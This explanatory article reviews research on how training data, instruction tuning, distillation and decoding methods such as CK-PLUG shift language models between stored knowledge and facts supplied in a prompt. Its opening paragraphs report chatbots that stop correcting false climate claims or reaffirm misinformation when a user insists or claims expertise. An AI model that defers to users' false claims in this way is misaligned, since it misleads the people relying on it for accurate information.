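Illingworth ran a small, similar test with 27 conversations about three false climate claims. Claude and Gemini opened every reply by saying the claim was false. The free version of ChatGPT stopped doing so in five of its nine conversations, and in four of those five the user had claimed to be a climate scientist. Seo and colleagues found that claimed expertise hardly mattered, but they tested short factual questions in a single message. Nine conversations are also too few to establish a difference.

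The University of Arizona study tested both valid and false corrections, but its seven models are now old. GPT-3.5 was the most likely to reaffirm misinformation that a user kept repeating, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the least likely. All seven were more vulnerable on obscure topics. DeepSeek-R1 appeared the easiest to persuade, mainly because it often replied with sarcasm that the researchers could not interpret reliably. When given a second chance, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 corrected all their errors. The full and mini versions of GPT-4o therefore did equally well with valid corrections, and only a harder test could detect any difference between them.

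## How training and decoding change the balance at a fixed size

Like Ministral-3 and Qwen3, Pythia 6.9B and OLMo 7B (an open model from the Allen Institute for AI) are nearly the same size but can respond very differently to false statements. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *How Training Data Shapes the Use of Parametric and In-Context Knowledge*, gave the base versions false statements about capitals. Pythia still gave the capital it had learned in training 87% of the time, and OLMo did so 55% of the time. Further training on Tulu, a collection of instructions and responses, lowered these figures to 18% and 21%, nearly closing the gap without changing the size of either model.

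The exact percentages depend on the prompt, and Fouilhé and colleagues got only 34% from the same Pythia base model.

The gap between models also depends on the test. *Parameters vs. Context* (Bi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested four chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on edited passages for Natural Questions. The memorization ratio ranged from 31% for Qwen2.5 to 56% for Mistral. On another dataset, the four models were within about three points of each other. The Natural Questions ratios are imprecise because about one in eight of Mistral's replies and one in six of Qwen's contained both answers.

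### Repetition, errors and rare facts in the training text

To find out which features of training text produce such differences, Kim and colleagues trained small eight-layer networks from scratch. Each run took four to six hours on one chip, so they could change one feature at a time. The training text described 50,000 invented people, each with a birth date, birth city, university and major. They regularly tested three things:

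- **Recall:** can the model complete a fact about a person from the training text, with no passage?
- **Reading:** can it answer about an unfamiliar person when the prompt describes that person and two others?
- **Conflict:** what does it answer about a familiar person when the prompt gives altered facts?

When each training document described a person only once, the model learned to recall facts but not to read them from a prompt, because it never had an earlier mention to copy. The researchers then wrote documents with two differently worded paragraphs about each of three people, in shuffled order. The model still had to recall a fact at its first mention but could copy it at the second. With these documents, it learned to read facts from the prompt and later to recall them. However, when the prompt contradicted a stored fact, the model followed the prompt even if it was almost certain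 of the stored answer.

Copying from the earlier paragraph worked because that paragraph was never wrong in the training text. Kim and colleagues then altered 1% of the facts in the earlier paragraph and left the later one correct, so copying would give the right answer only 99% of the time. Once the model could recall facts more reliably than that, recall worked better than copying, and the model switched to its stored answers when they conflicted with the text. But it also lost much of its ability to take facts from the text about unfamiliar people, for whom it had no stored answers.

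Making some people appear much more often than others prevented most of this loss. In the skewed version, the frequency of the r-th most common person was proportional to 1/r, so the tenth most common person appeared a tenth as often as the most common.

| Facts altered in the earlier paragraph | Reading accuracy, equal frequencies | Reading accuracy, skewed frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 31.5% | 84.0% |
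| 5% | 16.8% | 63.9% |
| 10% | 14.1% | 57.4% |

The model kept encountering rare people whose facts it had not memorized, so reading the prompt remained useful. When the prompt conflicted with a stored answer, the model came to favor the stored answer for the most common 5% of people and the prompt's answer for the rarest 5%. With skewed frequencies but no altered facts, it mostly followed the prompt even when it was confident of a stored answer.

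Kim and colleagues warn that developers who remove too much repetition from training text, or balance it too evenly, may weaken this ability. The warning goes somewhat beyond the evidence, because their experiments varied repetition within a document, while developers often remove whole duplicate documents. *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026) proposes a related risk for models trained on longer contexts. If the context already contains the relevant information, a model can reduce its loss by using that text instead of storing the information in its weights.

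Recall also failed to develop when Kim and colleagues increased the number of people to 100,000 or 200,000. They conclude that the facts exceeded the network's capacity, which would make the network's size part of the explanation. But if the number of training steps stayed the same, each of the 200,000 people appeared only a quarter as often as before, and too little repetition could explain the result equally well.

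The researchers found a similar sequence in real models when they tested saved copies of Pythia from different stages of training. Every model from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters first favored the prompt and later moved toward stored answers, and the larger models moved further. The balance in Pythia depended on how long a model had trained as well as on its size.

### Why instruction tuning can help and then hurt

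Goyal, Baek and colleagues (2024) found in *Context-Parametric Inversion* that instruction tuning at first makes models better at using the information users give them, but then partly reverses the gain. They tuned Llama2-7B, Pythia 6.9B and Mistral-7B on three common instruction datasets and tested them every 50 steps. The tests included altered biographies, invented world events and the Memo Trap quotations.

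During Llama2-7B's training on Tulu, the share of answers that followed the context rose from about 30% to 60%, then fell to about 35%. The model's average score on four standard benchmarks kept improving, so those benchmarks alone would not have revealed the decline. Telling the model to answer only from the context did not prevent the decline.

Goyal and colleagues tested three explanations on Llama2-7B with Alpaca, another instruction collection:

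1. **The model learned facts that contradicted the tests.** They removed the 5% of examples that named countries or capitals, but the decline on questions about capitals remained.
2. **Too few examples included any context.** They kept only the roughly 30% that did, and the decline remained.
3. **Many contexts repeated what the model already knew.** They removed the quarter of examples whose answers the model could predict best without the context. The decline almost disappeared.

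The third filter might remove an example that asks which country Lionel Messi plays for and supplies an overview of his career. The model can answer from the overview or from memory. Early in tuning, most of the error comes from examples that the model can't answer without the context, so training strengthens its use of the context. Once the model can answer those, more of the remaining error comes from examples like the one about Messi, and the model can reduce that error by relying more on memory.

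Goyal and colleagues proved that this can happen in a simplified transformer with one layer. They tracked the ratio

M = P(context's answer) / [P(context's answer) + P(stored answer)]

and showed that, with a suitable learning rate, M rises at the first training step and falls at the second. The proof illustrates the mechanism but does not establish that it operates in Llama. The filtering experiment is better evidence. Simply having less training data doesn't explain its result, because the second filter removed far more examples and did not stop the decline.

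These findings are consistent with the large shift toward the prompt that Kim and colleagues found in Pythia after tuning on Tulu. They compared the model only before and after tuning, and a model's reliance on the prompt can peak during tuning, then fall, and still end higher than it started. The net effect depends on the instruction data and on when the developer stops tuning, which may help explain why post-training moved Ministral-3 toward stored answers and Qwen3 away from them.

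The prompt's format can also hide a loss in the use of supplied text. In *On the Loss of Context Awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2025) found that instruction-tuned models became worse at using supplied text when the prompt was in chat format, with markers separating the user's turn from the model's. Fouilhé and colleagues left those markers out, so their tests could have missed such a loss. An earlier version, *On the Loss of Context-awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning* (2024), found that few examples in three instruction collections depended on supplied context. Its remedy was to add a special token to the examples that did during training. Adding the same token to a later prompt increased the model's attention to the user's text.

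### What different training methods reward

Training on passages with substituted answers had worked well for Longpre and colleagues, but its benefits were less general for instruction-tuned models. Goyal and colleagues added such passages to the Alpaca dataset, increasing its size by a tenth. The model followed the altered biographies more often but did no better on Memo Trap. Its accuracy on SQuAD, an ordinary reading test, fell from 76% to 62%, apparently because training it to accept altered facts had made it worse at using true passages.

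The training method matters too. *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery* (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model in nine ways. Training it to imitate answers to examples with knowledge conflicts raised its context-grounding score by only 0.044 over a matched control. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, raised the score by 0.36 to 0.60 across five models on questions like those in the training data.

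Much of the gain seems to have come from an ability the models already had. Before training, the researchers identified an internal direction associated with following context. Removing it suppressed the gains from both methods, while adding it to the original model reproduced 35% of DPO's gain. Post-training can therefore change which source a model favors without teaching it to read from scratch.

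Reinforcement learning can shift the balance toward either recall or the supplied evidence. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) compared the same model before and after such training and found that its decisions moved toward whatever behavior was rewarded, provided that behavior succeeded often enough during training. Rewarding only correct answers may therefore strengthen recall if the model can produce them without using the evidence.

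### Arbitrary labels as training data

One way to stop a model from relying on memory during training is to give it tasks it can't solve that way. Wei, Hou and colleagues (2023), in *Symbol Tuning Improves In-Context Learning in Language Models*, did this with Flan-PaLM, which instruction tuning had left unable to follow flipped labels. They took 22 datasets, removed the instructions and replaced labels such as "positive" with arbitrary words, numbers or strings of letters, so the model could learn what a label meant only from the examples in the prompt.

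They then tested the models on 11 new tasks with four examples per label. The table shows average accuracy before and after symbol tuning. Guessing would score 42.4%.

| Flan-PaLM model | Ordinary labels, with instructions | Arbitrary labels, with instructions | Arbitrary labels, no instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 63.9% → 57.6% | 42.4% → 58.2% | 44.2% → 52.8% |
| 62B | 74.3% → 75.5% | 57.0% → 71.4% | 50.5% → 60.3% |
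| 540B | 82.2% → 84.4% | 70.7% → 80.0% | 58.1% → 63.6% |

With arbitrary labels, the tuned 8B model slightly outscored the untuned 62B model, and the tuned 62B model slightly outscored the untuned 540B model. The margins were only 0.7 to 2.3 points on at most 1,100 questions, so it is safer to call each pair equal. Even so, a short period of tuning made up for a roughly sevenfold to ninefold difference in size.

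Among models with the same training, accuracy still rose with size, from 8B to 62B to 540B, both before and after tuning. After tuning, the smallest model did 6.3 points worse on tasks with ordinary labels and instructions. Wei and colleagues suspect that it overfitted to the arbitrary labels.

Symbol tuning raised accuracy on flipped labels by 26.5 points at 8B, 33.7 at 62B and 34.0 at 540B, although the training data contained no flipped labels. The models' average accuracy was still little better than guessing. The method mostly stopped them from using the labels' usual meanings, but did not make them reliable at applying the reversed ones.

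### More accurate answers that depend less on the document

In distillation, a smaller "student" model learns from a larger "teacher". Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found in *Better Answers, Weaker Evidence Control* that distillation can make the student more accurate on ordinary documents but less responsive to their contents. Their main student was the base version of Qwen3-4B, and the teacher was a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model.

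They used on-policy distillation, in which the student writes an answer and the teacher supplies its own probabilities for each next token. Training reduces the average difference between the two:

loss = average over tokens of Σᵥ p(v) × log [p(v) / r(v)]

Here p(v) is the probability the student gives to token v, and r(v) is the teacher's. Both models receive the same question and document.

The test used questions about scientific papers. For each question, the researchers made a second version of the paper, changing the fact that determined the answer (for example, from "improves" to "degrades") and updating every mention that depended on it. They checked that the new version supported only the new answer. The student then answered the question separately with each version.

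The *bypass rate* is how often the student gave the same answer with the edited paper, counting only the questions it got right with the original paper. The table shows results on QASPER, a set of questions about language-processing papers.

| Training of Qwen3-4B | Right, original paper | Right, edited paper | Bypass rate | Claims the paper supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the base model | 49.0% | 44.5% | 20.1% | 69.8% |
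| Correct answers only | 50.2% | 43.8% | 23.7% | 67.5% |
| Teacher's written reasoning | 51.4% | 42.3% | 29.6% | 64.2% |
| On-policy distillation | 52.4% | 39.2% | 35.8% | 57.0% |
| Distillation with paired papers | 51.9% | 42.7% | 25.9% | 65.4% |

The bypass rate covers only questions that a model first got right, so each model's rate comes from a different set of questions. As a share of all questions, bypass still nearly doubled, from about 10% in the base model to 19% after ordinary distillation.

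General sensitivity to edits doesn't explain this result. When the researchers reworded the key evidence without changing its meaning, the distilled model kept nearly all of its gain. But when they deleted the evidence, it correctly declined to answer in only 14.4% of cases, down from 22.0%. The bypass rate also rose by 20 points on the quarter of questions where the base model most strongly favored the original answer without seeing the paper, compared with 5 points on the quarter where it favored that answer least.

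A simplified model from the paper helps explain how both changes can happen together. Let u be the student's preference for the original answer from the question alone, and v the influence of the document. The total preference for the original answer is u + v with the original document and u − v with the edited one. If u = 1 and v = 2, the totals are 3 and −1, so the student correctly changes its answer when the document is edited. If training raises u to 2.5, the totals become 4.5 and 0.5. The student then prefers the right answer more strongly with the original document but gives the wrong answer with the edited one.

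Training with one document per question can't distinguish an increase in u from an increase in v. Xu and colleagues therefore trained on pairs of papers that supported different answers to the same question, and penalized the student unless it favored each paper's own answer by a set margin. A student that ignored the papers could get at most half of these answers right. Across two datasets and two student sizes, training on pairs kept 80% to 85% of the accuracy gain on original papers and recovered 54% to 66% of the loss on edited ones. The 4B student still did worse than the base model on edited QASPER papers.

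Distillation does not have to cause this loss. When the researchers showed the teacher, but not the student, which passage determined the answer, the student scored 60.6% on original papers and 52.6% on edited ones. Its bypass rate fell to 14.8%, below the base model's. However, this method requires someone to mark that passage for every training question.

Student size had no consistent effect on the loss in accuracy. On QASPER, ordinary distillation lowered accuracy on edited papers by 3.4 points in a 1.7-billion-parameter student and 5.3 points in the 4-billion-parameter one. On PeerQA, whose questions come from peer reviews, the smaller student lost 4.5 points and the larger one lost 2.6.

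### Changing the balance while the model answers

Software can also shift the balance without any training. Bi and colleagues' method, CK-PLUG, changes how the software chooses each token. It works as follows:

1. Calculate the next token's probabilities twice, with the passage in the prompt (P₁) and without it (P₀). Both calculations include the question and the answer so far.
2. Measure the uncertainty of each set as its entropy, H = −Σ p × log₂ p, which is higher when the probabilities are more evenly spread.
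3. Calculate the confidence gain, H₀ − H₁. If it is negative, the passage has made the model less certain, and the method treats this as a sign of conflict.
4. If there is no sign of conflict, use P₁ as usual.
5. If there is, take the leading candidates from both sources and score each one with a control α between 0 and 1:

score = α × log P₀ + (1 − α) × log (P₁ / P₀)

6. Convert the scores back into probabilities, choose a token and repeat.

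The score depends only on the model's prediction without the passage when α = 1, and only on the change caused by the passage when α = 0. At α = 0.5, the P₀ terms cancel and leave half of log P₁, which keeps the candidates in their usual order. This explains why the results at 0.5 were close to those of the unmodified models.

Suppose a model gives Argentina a 90% probability of being world champion without a news report and 55% with one, and gives Spain the rest in both cases. The report raises entropy from 0.47 to 0.99 bits, so the method adjusts the probabilities. Spain's becomes 88% with α = 0, while Argentina's returns to 90% with α = 1. If the report had instead raised Spain's probability to 95%, entropy would have fallen and the method would have left the answer unchanged. The method can also leave a wrong answer unchanged when a false report makes the model fully confident in it.

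On Natural Questions passages with substituted answers, CK-PLUG moved Llama 3 8B's memorization ratio from 9.9% at α = 0 to 71.9% at α = 1, a range of 62 points with the same weights. The CK-PLUG abstract gives the unmodified model's ratio as 42.1%, but *Parameters vs. Context* (2025), an earlier version with the full results, lists 43.5% for the unmodified model and 42.1% for α = 0.5.

This control adds computation because it needs a second prediction for every token. It also needs access to the model's full probabilities, which a service that returns only text does not provide. Extreme settings can damage the writing. With α = 0, Llama 3 8B began one answer with the nonword "Dynastyczal", and Llama 2 7B repeated an editing error from its passage, which described a "Category 21" hurricane.

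The method does much less damage when it is applied only where there are signs of conflict. When Bi and colleagues applied it to every token with α = 0, the share of Llama 2 7B's replies that contained either expected answer fell from 78.9% to 30.7%. With the limit, the share was 74.8%. The exact limit is unclear. The appendix gives a stricter threshold for each model, but the printed formula requires the entropy without the passage to be negative, which is impossible.

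An operator also has to know whether to trust the passage or the model. An automatic version sets α = H₁ / (H₀ + H₁), which gives more weight to whichever source leaves the model more certain. This version improved 20 of 24 results over ordinary retrieval across four models and six tasks, mostly by less than two points. However, a model can be certain of an outdated fact, so its certainty is a weak guide to whether an answer is true.

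Training can limit how well such controls work. Kim and colleagues doubled the output of the attention heads that promoted the prompt's answer in two small networks of the same size and design. In the network trained without altered facts, the share of stored answers about common people fell from 19.5% to 9.3%. In the one trained with 1% altered facts, it was still 74.8%, down from 97.0%.

### What this means for commercial models

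Undisclosed training could account for some of the differences between commercial models. In FaithEval, GPT-4o recognized conflicting documents 36 percentage points more often than GPT-4o mini. Instruction tuning changed the rate at which Pythia gave stored answers by 69 points, with no change in size. The two tests measure different things, but training alone could plausibly produce a gap as large as the one between the OpenAI models. If a company distills its light model from its full one, distillation may also have made the light model less responsive to evidence.

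A model can keep rejecting a correction without being large, or accept every passage without being small. A new version's better score on ordinary documents doesn't show that it uses them more, since Xu and colleagues' distilled student also improved on that measure.

Customers can still find out which product uses their documents better, because the paired-document test needs only the models' written answers. A law firm, for example, could change a deadline in a contract, revise every clause that depends on it, and ask each model for the deadline once with each version. The firm would have to repeat the test after each model update, since a developer can change the training or decoding without changing the model's size.
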